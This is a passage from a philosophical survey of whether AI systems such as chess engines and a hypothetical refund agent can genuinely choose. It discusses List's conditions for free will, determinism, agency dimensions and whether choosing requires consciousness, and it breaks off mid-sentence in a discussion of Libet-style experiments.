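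These examples are poor tests of agency. Whether the photograph shows a dog is a matter of fact, so it makes no sense to create a reason for it to be a dog. A person who couldn't tell should look for more evidence, which is roughly what the methods based on frequency and confidence do. The hiring example is better, but Swanepoel and Corks describe a tie as a case of *equal* reasons, for which Chang recommends picking. The rejected candidate might reasonably have preferred a coin toss to a decision based on the debate club. Even if current systems cannot create reasons, someone who drifts into a legal career doesn't create one either, and Chang still describes that person as intentionally choosing it.

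### What counts as an option

A decision-maker's options are surprisingly hard to define. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, begins with what a person *can* do. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever they think about it, whereas a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on their beliefs and desires. On this account, a person can do something if different beliefs or desires would have led them to a decision after which they would have done it. Their behaviour can still be predictable, though whether a deterministic system has real alternatives is a separate dispute.

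Not every description of a possible act is an option, however. Suppose a walker finds a berry that is probably a blueberry but has a 10% chance of being a poisonous tutsan berry. The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by expected utility, which one version calculates as:

EU(*X*) = Σ *U*(*O*) × *Cr*(*O* | *X*)

*U*(*O*) is the value of an outcome *O*, and *Cr*(*O* | *X*) is the probability the walker assigns to *O* given *X*. Suppose eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a tutsan berry −50 and leaving the bush alone 0. "Eat this berry" has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1, so the walker should leave it. "Eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 1, because that description rules out poisoning. Counting it as an option would mean the walker should eat the berry, so it can't be one, even if the berry is in fact a blueberry.

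Even "eat this berry" isn't certain to succeed, because the walker might suddenly be unable to move. Schwarz's solution starts from a robot that can command its motors to move left. The command might have an 80% chance of moving it, or 50% if the floor is likely to be slippery. The robot's option is the command itself, which it represents by an internal label, and it learns from experience what tends to follow. Schwarz thinks human decisions work in much the same way. A decision is whatever internal state controls behaviour in line with the agent's beliefs and desires, and it need not be conscious. This is how Schwarz's model defines the word, not an argument against those who think choosing requires experience.

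The refund agent's options are the commands it can send to the shop's payment system. "Refund an honest customer" is not among them if the agent can't tell whether the customer is honest, for the same reason that "eat a blueberry" isn't an option for the walker. The option can usually be described as "refund whoever made this claim". These commands are still the agent's options even though it produces them as fragments of text. An experienced marksman controls thousands of tiny joint adjustments without thinking of them in those terms, and we still say that the marksman chose to shoot at the target.

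### Choice machines

A system can have options in this sense without comparing them. A thermostat has two possible commands, heating on and heating off. If we treat its reading as a belief and its set value as a desire, different beliefs or desires would have led it to send the other command, but it doesn't compare the two.

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher distinguishes two kinds of machine. A *situation-action machine* has rules that link situations to actions. A *choice machine* represents several possible actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the one whose outcome best serves its goals. The thermostat is a situation-action machine because it doesn't represent what the heating would achieve.

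The chess engine is a choice machine when it searches. If a programmer changed its rules so that stalemate counted as a win, it would start aiming for stalemates without anyone telling it which move to play in each position. But many engines play their first few moves from an opening book, a stored table of positions and recommended replies. While using the book, the same engine is a situation-action machine. It might play the same move either way, so Drescher's distinction applies to how a move came about, not to the engine as a whole.

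The same is true of the refund agent. If the shop's instructions say to refuse any claim made more than 30 days after delivery, and the agent refuses one on day 45 for that reason, it has applied a situation-action rule. If the instructions leave a case open, the agent might work out where a refund, a replacement or store credit would leave the customer and compare the results. The shop could look for evidence of this by telling the agent that replacements now take six weeks, without saying what to do about it. An agent that compares outcomes should begin to offer refunds to customers who need the item soon. But the model might also do this because it learned from its training data that long delays go with refunds, so consequences that are unlikely to appear in that data would make a better test.

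## Ascribing choice because it explains behaviour

The shop would find it hard to tell from the model's arithmetic whether its refund agent compares outcomes. People have a similar problem with one another. Without inspecting a colleague's neurons, they say that she chose the early train because she wanted to be home by six. They accept the explanation because it makes sense of what she did and helps them predict what she will do tomorrow. Some philosophers apply the same standard to machines.

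### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, one assumes it will work as its designer intended. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring then, without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

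A person playing against a chess engine can use the intentional stance. She can't calculate its next move from the electrical state of its chips, and working through its program by hand would take far too long. But if she assumes that the engine wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen, she can predict that it will probably take the queen.

Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is an intentional system by definition. McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate once it is useful enough. This seems to make whether something has beliefs depend on who is predicting its behaviour. Dennett replied that the patterns in behaviour that make such predictions work exist whether or not anyone notices them.

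### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List uses the intentional stance to ask whether a machine could have free will. List takes free will to include the capacity to choose between courses of action, so the argument also applies to choice.

The first is that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
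- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three. A sleepwalker who harms someone by accident does not.

The second premise is that we may conclude that a system meets these conditions if we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. It follows that an AI system whose behaviour is best explained in terms of goals, options and control has free will.

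List treats explanatory success as evidence that a system is an agent, whereas Dennett sometimes treated it as the definition of an agent. List compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. So an intentional explanation can succeed and still mislead. Suppose the shop's "refund agent" is a clerk typing replies in a back room. Customers would explain the rulings very well by ascribing beliefs and goals to the software, but those beliefs and goals would be the clerk's.

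List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. Critics object that a language model only produces text that fits statistical patterns. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List answers that a system trained only to predict text might develop internal states that track the world, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether current models have such states is an empirical question.

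List argues that one system can have several correct descriptions, in reply to the further objection that the agent is "really" just arithmetic. Engineers can correctly describe a computer both as electricity flowing through chips and as running a spreadsheet. For the same reason, List ascribes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it.

### Explanations that presuppose options

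According to List, an intentional explanation assumes that the agent has several possible options, somehow evaluates them in the light of its goals, and takes one on that basis. Suppose a customer asks why an agent gave her store credit. The explanation might be that it could have given cash, credit or a replacement, rated them by how well they would satisfy her at a reasonable cost, and rated credit highest. The second and third assumptions depend on the first. "Because credit was cheaper" explains what the agent did only if it could have given something more expensive.

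List concludes that anyone who accepts an intentional explanation of a system's behaviour is committed to its having alternatives. But the explanation might only need options that the agent *represents*, whether or not it could really take them. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that decision theorists already separate the options someone has from the ones they consider. For example, the shop's payment system might accept partial refunds, although the agent never considers giving one. This shows that an agent can have options it doesn't consider, but not that it could have taken another option in exactly the state it was in, which is where determinism becomes a problem.

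Dennett sometimes held that acting freely does not require alternatives. He cited Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers "I can do no other" and yet, Dennett thought, acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to abandon. A refund agent that never pays late claims is in a comparable position if the payment system would accept a command to pay one.

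### Working through the two counterfactuals

The condition of causal control rests on a definition. A mental state is a *difference-making cause* of an action if two statements are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the person would also perform it.

List gives the example of raising an arm to vote yes in a committee. The arm would stay down without the intention to vote yes, and would go up again at a similar meeting if the person had that intention.

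Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph, and the agent refunds her. The proposed explanation is that the agent represents the kettle as damaged on arrival.

The shop could test the first counterfactual by sending the same message with a photograph of an intact kettle. If the agent pays anyway, perhaps because it pays every claim under £20, representing the kettle as damaged made no difference. The shop could test the second by keeping the damage and changing details that should not matter, for example by making the message rude, writing it in Portuguese or replacing the kettle with a toaster. If the agent notes the damage each time but refuses to pay rude customers, the damage is only part of the explanation.

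Random sampling can undermine the second counterfactual even if the agent's representations are accurate, because the same evaluation can lead to a refund on one draw and a refusal on the next. By List's standard, lowering the sampling temperature gives the agent's evaluation more control over the agent's actions.

The definition also explains why List looks for causes among beliefs and goals rather than in the details of the hardware or algorithm. The exact pattern of numbers in the model also led to the refund, but if the customer had misspelled "kettle", the numbers would have been slightly different and the agent would presumably still have paid. So the exact pattern fails the first counterfactual, while the representation of damage may pass both.

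The shop's tests are imperfect because changing a message changes many internal states at once. Isolating one representation would require altering it inside the model while keeping the message the same.

### The objection from determinism

A program's current state and its instructions fix what it does next, so it seems that the refund agent could not have ruled differently. Sampling doesn't avoid this, because software usually computes its "random" numbers with a formula that always produces the same draws from the same starting number, called the seed.

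The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's *consequence argument* raises the same difficulty for people. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything anyone does. Nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws, so nobody would have a choice about what they do. List reports a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers thought free will compatible with determinism. Some of these philosophers can say that free will doesn't require alternatives, but List can't, because alternatives are one of his three conditions for it.

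List answers that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. In List's toy model, each detailed state has exactly one successor. But if we group the detailed states into coarser ones, a coarse state can have several successors.

For the refund agent, let the detailed state be every number in the program, including the seed, and let the coarse state be what the agent believes and aims at. Suppose it believes the kettle is damaged and rates a refund and a replacement about equally. With seed 17 it gives a refund, and with seed 18 a replacement. Each detailed state leads to one outcome, but the coarse state they share can lead to either. List holds that we should settle what an agent can do at the level at which we describe agents. The abstract of *What's wrong with the consequence argument* therefore says that van Inwagen's argument involves a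 "category mistake", because it mixes the two levels.

Critics object that the second branch exists only for someone who doesn't know the seed. In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) imagine a video game player who thinks she can bring about either of two situations, although the code underlying her current situation leads only to the first. If she learned how the code worked, she would be right to conclude that she had no genuine alternative. They also argue that List has to ignore some facts about the past, a move that traditional compatibilists make openly and that has drawbacks. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) uses a simple probabilistic model to argue that List's own assumptions imply that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise.

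List replies that the definition of indeterminism among coarse states does not refer to detailed ones, so the critics only repeat what the model already assumes. This is correct about the definition but does not show that this kind of possibility is the kind choosing requires. List also argues that scientists treat other higher-level phenomena as real when they cannot explain things without them, and that there may be no most basic level to privilege. The point about a most basic level helps little with software, because engineers can save a program's complete state and, on suitable hardware, rerun it with the same result.

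Knowles (2025) offers a better defence in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*. Any claim about what someone could have done holds some facts fixed and lets others vary. Holding more facts fixed does not bring us closer to what is *really* possible. If we held every fact fixed, including future ones, only what actually happens would be possible, even in a world without determinism. So an engineer who knows the seed has not shown that the agent had only one real option.

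But Knowles agrees with the critics that freedom cannot depend on ignorance, and finds List's reasons for looking only at higher-level facts unconvincing. Knowles would instead hold the external circumstances fixed and leave open the agent's desires and values. This fits the way we use a lack of alternatives as an excuse. We can excuse someone because anyone would have done the same in those circumstances, but not because anyone exactly like them would have done the same.

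This account suits the refund agent better than the branching model does. The agent's beliefs and goals are the same on both branches, so only the seed explains why the branches differ. List denies that having options makes a choice random. Someone who dislikes alcohol will predictably order a soft drink even though wine is available. But by Schwarz's test, the wine is an option because she would have ordered it and got it if her desires had been different, not because her present preferences leave the order open.

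On Knowles's approach, the agent could have refused the claim for the kettle if an agent with other priorities could have refused it with the same message, records and payment system. This is true however much the engineer knows about the seed. It is less clear whether the shop's instructions are part of the agent's values or its circumstances, but this matters mainly for responsibility.

### Thermostats, chess engines and natural selection

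One can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. On this stance, a thermostat "believes" that the room is cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating. List avoids ascribing free will to thermostats by ascribing it only where treating a system as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A mechanical explanation of the thermostat works just as well and is simpler.

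*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes the thermostat on different grounds, because it cannot adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep turning it on as the room got colder.

List also excludes the chess computer, because one could describe it without mentioning choice, as a function that assigns the next position to each position. But nobody could write that function out as a table, and the only short way to specify it is to say that the machine plays the move with the highest score, which again describes it as choosing. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this, and the argument seems right. The chess computer is much harder to exclude than the thermostat, and it scores the moves it rejects, so the explanation also describes an actual mechanism.

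List's standard could also be too broad. List says that if a system is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is practically infeasible, we have the same grounds for ascribing choice to it as we have with people. But complexity alone is not enough. Nobody can predict a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, yet meteorologists use air pressure and temperature, not intentions. Similarly, nobody could trace every birth and death that produced the eagle's eye, and biologists readily talk about what an eye is *for*, but variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction still explain the eye without anything that evaluates eyes.

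An intentional explanation therefore has to do better than every rival, including other high-level ones. List mostly compares it with descriptions of microstates and algorithms, and leaves out Dennett's design stance. When the refund agent refuses a late claim because its instructions say to, we can predict the refusal from the design stance. The intentional explanation has an advantage only where the instructions leave the case open and the agent's rulings vary sensibly with what each remedy would achieve.

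### Martela's stronger claim

List sets out criteria without claiming that any current system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that language-model agents already do. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional assassin drone. In the abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he describes agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units to set goals, turn them into plans and adjust those plans in response to feedback. He argues that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of how both examples behave is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on intentions.

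Martela calls this *functional* free will. He distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes, and he does not claim that the agents are conscious. List rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound inferior. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

The drone is fictional, so it cannot support a claim about existing systems. Voyager can, and it would be difficult to explain why it was gathering materials without mentioning what it was going to make. This is good evidence that Voyager has goals, but weaker evidence that it meets the other two conditions. Martela's "only viable" also implies that no explanation in terms of Voyager's separate units would do as well, which is hard to establish.

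Martela doesn't think free will in AI excuses developers. In ZME Science's interview *Does AI have free will?*, he compared an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. Similarly, Martela thinks a drone's developer would be mainly responsible.

### Decisions made elsewhere

Others think that saying "the AI decided" hides the people who decided. In the post *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, Robin Hill, a philosopher at the University of Wyoming, argues that a program only "implements decisions made elsewhere". COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. According to Hill, "COMPAS decides that B is a greater risk than D" is short for saying that factors which the company's staff selected, quantified and prioritised in advance give B a higher number. A trading program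 that sells a falling share is applying a threshold that somebody set. Even with a learned model, people picked the examples it was trained to match.

Hill concedes that such paraphrases are unwieldy and that English lacks a suitable verb. Programmers know that "decides" is shorthand, but the public may take it literally. People may then try to persuade or improve a program when they should refuse to let anyone use it on them.

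Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy the systems for their own purposes. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome and a moment of conscious decision. AI systems get their purposes from outside, and any variation in their results comes from randomness that developers built in.

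Hill's paraphrase works well for the loan-scoring model, whose formula and cut-off apply a policy that the bank adopted. It works less well for the refund agent. Suppose a kettle cracks on its third use, and the agent's instructions don't say whether that counts as a fault. The shop decided to let the agent rule on claims, but nobody at the shop ruled on this one.

Hill could reply that the ruling still follows from the program, the instructions and the training. But if determinism is true, a human clerk's ruling also follows from earlier conditions, including how the shop trained her, and we still say that she decided. A conscientious clerk may also be very predictable, so predictability doesn't distinguish her from the agent. Hill therefore needs some other difference, and Rehak's list includes some candidates. Experiments can test whether models have internal representations, but whether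 a decision must be conscious is a separate philosophical dispute.

The political point holds even if the agent does choose. A manager who delegates refunds to a clerk still has to answer for how the shop treats its customers, and cannot avoid this by saying that the clerk decided.

### Revising one's own goals

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for free will. It separates three levels. *Functional autonomy* is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without human intervention at the time. *Strong free will* adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. *Moral responsibility* adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. The paper places all current AI systems at the first level and argues that List's conditions describe only functional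 autonomy. It warns that calling this free will would let developers say "the system decided, not us".

One of their three reasons for requiring more is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its goals, whereas developers set an AI system's goals. This objection mainly concerns responsibility. Another reason is the claim that List treats descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal power. This misreads List, whose third condition requires beliefs and goals to be the difference-making causes of an agent's actions.

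The third reason is that, in experiments, people are more willing to ascribe free will to a robot if they think it is conscious and can feel emotions such as guilt and pride. How people use the term "free will" is relevant to what it means, but they might be wrong about what free will requires, or might be thinking mainly of blame.

The critique does little to weaken the claim that such systems *choose*, since it describes functional autonomy itself as an ability "to choose and adapt". People seldom revise their ultimate goals when they choose a train or a sandwich, so a system that can't revise its goals might still choose in the ordinary way. List agrees that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thinking. The remaining disagreement is over whether the term "free will" applies to a system at the first level, and whether caring about values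 requires feeling anything.

### Agency in several dimensions

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions of agency instead of giving a single verdict. None of the dimensions requires consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency turn out to need it. The table shows how two of the cases rate on these dimensions.

| Dimension | What raises the rating | Chess engine | Refund agent |
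|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations; at a higher level, calculating the value of outcomes | High: it scores the results of possible moves | At least minimal; higher if it compares what the remedies achieve |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without prompting; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low | Low for starting, since it waits for a claim; higher for learning |
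| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Low: it only changes a game | Higher: its payments take effect without approval |
| Planning | Making long sequences of connected decisions, using learned knowledge of what leads to what | Limited: it looks far ahead, but by a method that programmers wrote | Limited: a few steps for each claim |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or revise them | None | Uncertain: it writes out reasons, which may not involve reflecting on them |

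Dung says one system has more agency than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. If the engine is better at calculating the value of outcomes, neither it nor the refund agent has more agency than the other. A system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. Dung puts pocket calculators in this group because there is no state they keep seeking, and the loan-scoring model seems to belong there too.

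The first dimension matters most for choosing. Dung separates *goal-directed control* from *habitual control*, in which a system has only learned which actions tend to work. This distinction is close to Drescher's between choice machines and situation-action machines. Psychologists test for goal-directed control in animals by *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing to it, and see whether it presses less before it can learn that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. Telling the refund agent that replacements now take six weeks is a similar test. Passing it would show that the agent is capable of goal-directed control in general, but not that it compared outcomes in every ruling.

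## Whether choosing requires consciousness

An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever less once its food has become unappealing, without knowing whether the rat feels anything. Philosophers who think choosing requires phenomenal consciousness believe a system could pass every such test and still not choose. Some argue that a system without experience has no thoughts about anything, others that it has no desires, and others that nothing matters to it.

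### Having something in mind

A diner who chooses salad over soup must have thoughts about both. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. It is not limited to intentional action, since a belief that it is raining has intentionality even if nobody acts on it. The American philosopher John Searle argued that only a being capable of consciousness can have states that are about anything. If he was right, a chess engine without that capacity has no thoughts about its moves and so cannot choose between them.

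Searle's argument starts from the fact that a thought presents its object in a particular way, which he called the thought's *aspectual shape*. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing it of the morning star. Choices work the same way. A diner may order a wine because it is the cheapest without realising that it is also the sweetest. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

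1. Unconscious beliefs and desires really are about things, because they explain what people do.
2. Any state that is about something presents it under some aspect.
3. An unconscious state is nothing but activity in neurons, and nothing about neurons settles the aspect.
4. So an unconscious state can get its aspect only from the way it would present its object if it were conscious.
5. So every unconscious state that is about something could become conscious.

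Searle's *connection principle* holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. "Could" needs a precise meaning here, because in some remote sense even an amoeba could be conscious. Kriegel takes it to mean that the laws of psychology allow the state to become conscious. On that reading, being able to imagine a conscious chess engine does not show that the engine's states meet the condition.

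Kriegel regards the third step as the most contentious. Many philosophers hope to explain aboutness through the causal links between neurons and things outside the head. Searle objected that these links cannot distinguish a thought about rabbits from a thought about undetached rabbit parts, since rabbits and their undetached parts always occur together. Kriegel replies that something must also make a *conscious* thought a thought about rabbits. If it is a natural relation between the brain and rabbits, unconscious states could presumably stand in that relation too. If it is not, aboutness lies outside the natural world, which many philosophers would find harder to accept than the failure of Searle's argument.

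Unconscious states might also explain behaviour without having a definite aspect. In Kriegel's example, a fish flees from a whale. There may be no answer to whether its brain state is about the whale or about undetached whale parts, yet the state explains why the fish fled. This suggests that choosing requires only that the chooser's states be definite enough to tell its options apart. The refund agent has to represent a refund and a replacement differently, but it does not have to settle whether it is dealing with a kettle or with undetached kettle parts, because none of its commands treats them differently.

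Searle's principle is one version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) calls the phenomenal intentionality theory. According to its main form, every actual state that is about something either consists in experience or owes its content at least partly to states that do. Some supporters argue that only experience can make content definite. They borrow Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as if they meant quus. These supporters hold that what it is like to think of addition determines which operation the person means.

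The refund agent's record is open to the same doubt. Its rulings so far fit the rule "refund broken goods" and also the rule "refund broken goods until next March, then refuse everything". But a clerk's rulings fit both rules too, so the argument works only if the clerk has a distinctive experience of meaning the first. The encyclopedia notes that the existence of such experiences is controversial. It also points out that if the physical facts don't determine content and experience does, then experience must be something in addition to the physical facts.

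The theory also does not clearly rule out choosers without experience. In one version, a state that involves no experience has the content that an ideally rational interpreter with experiences would ascribe to it. Such an interpreter might well ascribe content to a chess engine. The general form of the theory also covers only actual states, so it allows that some possible beings have thoughts without any experience. The claim that choosing *requires* consciousness needs a stronger premise.

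Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's ideas to language models. Keshet argues that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with the wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer, since they only sample from statistical patterns learned from text. On this view, even a model that writes out several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent one is selecting by a score, not recognising a reason as a reason.

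Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but whether the scoring before the draw evaluates the options is a separate question. The most testable part of the argument is the claim that a model trained only on text connects words only with other words. Keshet allows that models trained on images and sound have some connection with the world, but argues that it is weak because text dominates what they produce. But this connection comes in degrees, and a robot with a good camera could have a strong one without feeling anything. So even if this part of the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that thinking requires experience.

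### Wanting something

The diner also wants something. On the pleasure-based theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to be pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. If pleasure is always felt, and choosing requires desire, then a system without feelings cannot choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports two arguments the philosopher Galen Strawson gives for the theory. The first is that a desire must be about something and that this requires consciousness, which depends on the kind of argument Searle made. The second is that we can conceive of creatures who cannot act at all but are pleased by some things and displeased by others, and they would seem to have desires. At most, this second argument shows that a creature can have desires without being disposed to act, not that desires require feelings.

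Critics object that pleasure normally results from satisfying a desire, and that a cause is distinct from its effect. The most widely held theory, according to the encyclopedia, defines desire without reference to feeling. On this theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her some. The refund agent could therefore have desires, provided it has beliefs. A third theory identifies desires with representations that drive learning from rewards. On that theory, a refund agent whose parameters stopped changing when training ended would seem to have no present desires, even if its training had relied on rewards.

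Someone could also accept that desire depends on pleasure but deny that pleasure has to be felt. Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. But Carruthers regards pleasure as a signal of how good something is for the organism's survival and reproduction, and holds that it can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat. This version of the theory does not support a consciousness requirement, though it may still exclude the chess engine, because nothing the engine does helps or harms its survival.

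In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and that none of these needs to involve experience. Kaitlyn acts on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold that belief. Ambre may feel her arm grow heavy as she raises it, but the feeling is not part of her intention to raise it. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel anything in wanting it.

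The marker is an easy case because Thea wants it only as a means. An opponent could agree that instrumental desires are unfelt but insist that they derive from a desire for something for its own sake, and that this desire is felt. Semler therefore traces Thea's desire for the marker to her desire to share her knowledge, and argues that this too lacks any felt character, perhaps because the goal is abstract. Thea might eventually feel fulfilled, but she doesn't when she reaches for the marker.

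This shows that someone can have an ultimate desire without feeling anything at the time. The pleasure-based theory already allows for that, since a person can be disposed to feel pleasure without feeling any. A better test is a teacher who works to share what she knows but would never be pleased when a student understood or disappointed when none did. Many people would hesitate to say that she *wants* to share her knowledge, though others would say that she wants to but takes no joy in it. Semler's examples don't settle this, because they all involve people who have feelings. Semler's position on ultimate desires gets its support from the theory that defines a desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action.

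That theory has its own difficulty, which the philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated with a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy it and doesn't think any good will come of it. His disposition explains his behaviour but doesn't make it sensible. Quinn thought the man lacked a judgement that what he was doing was good in some way. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, would say that he lacks feelings of attraction, since they argue that desires give us reasons to act only insofar as they dispose us to have such feelings. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, thinks either a value judgement or a feeling can make an action sensible.

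A chess engine resembles the man in Quinn's example who is disposed to turn on any silent radio he sees. It steers towards checkmate and presumably has no view about whether winning is good. But suppose the man sees two silent radios and goes to the one he can reach without climbing on a chair. Though his aim makes no sense, he has compared two ways of pursuing it and taken the better one, so it seems right to say that he chose which radio to turn on first. Even if Quinn's example shows that a disposition to act is not a good reason for acting, a system without good reasons for its goals may still choose between means.

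### Having something at stake

Where a parcel goes does not matter to a machine that sorts parcels into red and blue vans, so one might think the machine does not choose. The argument has three premises: a system chooses only if the options matter to it, they matter to it only if they can be good or bad for it, and things can be good or bad only for a being with feelings.

Mogensen defends the third premise. Many theories of well-being make it depend on feelings in some way, and a general reason for this is that whatever is good for someone cannot leave them emotionally unmoved. Mogensen imagines a lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him but turns glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks the lawyer's belief is wrong.

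The second premise is weaker, because people care about things other than their own well-being. Mogensen's example is a vegan whose housemate secretly adds meat to her stew. If she avoids meat on moral grounds, the housemate has interfered with something that matters to her, whether or not it affects her well-being. Similarly, someone who divides an estate between a nephew and a hospital cares about a result they will not live to see.

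Mogensen goes on to describe an agent called Artemis, who judges accurately what is worth doing, reflects on her desires, and acts on her conclusions, but never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. The philosopher David Chalmers calls conscious beings of this sort *Vulcans*. It would be strange to say that Artemis never chooses anything, and if she does choose, then choosing requires neither pleasure nor well-being. (Carissa Véliz's related argument about feeling and valuing concerns moral agency.)

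Vulcans are conscious, however, so consciousness might be necessary for some other reason. Mogensen's preferred reason is that self-government requires rational beliefs, and that beliefs based on perception get their justification from experience. When someone looks out at a snow-covered garden, the experience of seeing the snow helps to justify the belief that it has snowed. This might show that a being without experience cannot be fully rational, but it doesn't show that such a being cannot choose. People often make choices based on unjustified beliefs, as when someone backs a horse because its name appeared in a dream.

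### What to say about a zombie

In philosophy, a *zombie* is a hypothetical being that is physically, or at least functionally, just like a human being but has no experiences. It has access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. A woman and her zombie double, in two identical restaurants, might both look at the menu, say that they had soup for lunch, and order the salad. The arguments commit their supporters to different views on whether the double chose the salad.

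| Position | What the zombie lacks | Whether it chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's connection principle | Any thought about salad | No |
| Desire as a disposition to felt pleasure | Any desire for salad | No |
| Semler's account of action | Experience, but no belief, desire or intention | Yes |
| Consciousness as a kind of functional organisation | Nothing, since a functional duplicate would be conscious | The case is impossible |

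Those who answer "no" have to say that nearly everything the zombie's friends would say to explain its order is false, even though those explanations predict the zombie's behaviour as well as they predict the woman's. They might say that the zombie *quasi-chose*, where quasi-choosing is the same as choosing except that it involves no experience. But then they need to explain why this is a difference in choosing, rather than in something else, such as how we ought to treat the chooser. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill Vulcans for a trivial benefit but, on Mogensen's reading, thinks one could reasonably hold that killing zombies for such a benefit is permissible.

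Those who think a philosophical zombie can choose cannot use the example to persuade their opponents, who will deny that a zombie has beliefs or desires. The example shows that the two sides disagree about whether beliefs and desires require consciousness, but it does not settle the question.

The last row of the table comes from theories that identify consciousness with a way of processing information. According to global workspace theories, for example, a state is conscious when its content is available to the mind's many specialised subsystems. Mogensen suggests that a mind without something like this might be unable to govern itself, because its parts would not act from a single point of view. If both claims are true, any sophisticated chooser must be conscious, but only because the organisation that makes it a chooser also makes it conscious. Mogensen notes that the match could be imperfect,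 since an agent might need an integrated point of view without needing the separate subsystems that the theory describes.

A zombie has all of a person's capacities except experience, so if zombies cannot choose, no system without experience can. Even if zombies can choose, the chess engine and the refund agent might still be unable to, because neither has anything like a person's full set of capacities.

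### When people become aware of deciding

Psychologists have instead tried to find out what consciousness contributes when people choose. The best-known experiment is by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues, in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983). Five participants flexed a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow voltage change that precedes voluntary movements and becomes visible when researchers average recordings from many of them.

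When participants had not planned the movement, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, but participants reported that they first wanted to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Many readers concluded that the brain decides first and that awareness of the decision comes too late to affect it.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene offered another explanation in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). In their model, activity *x* changes in each small step of time Δ*t* by

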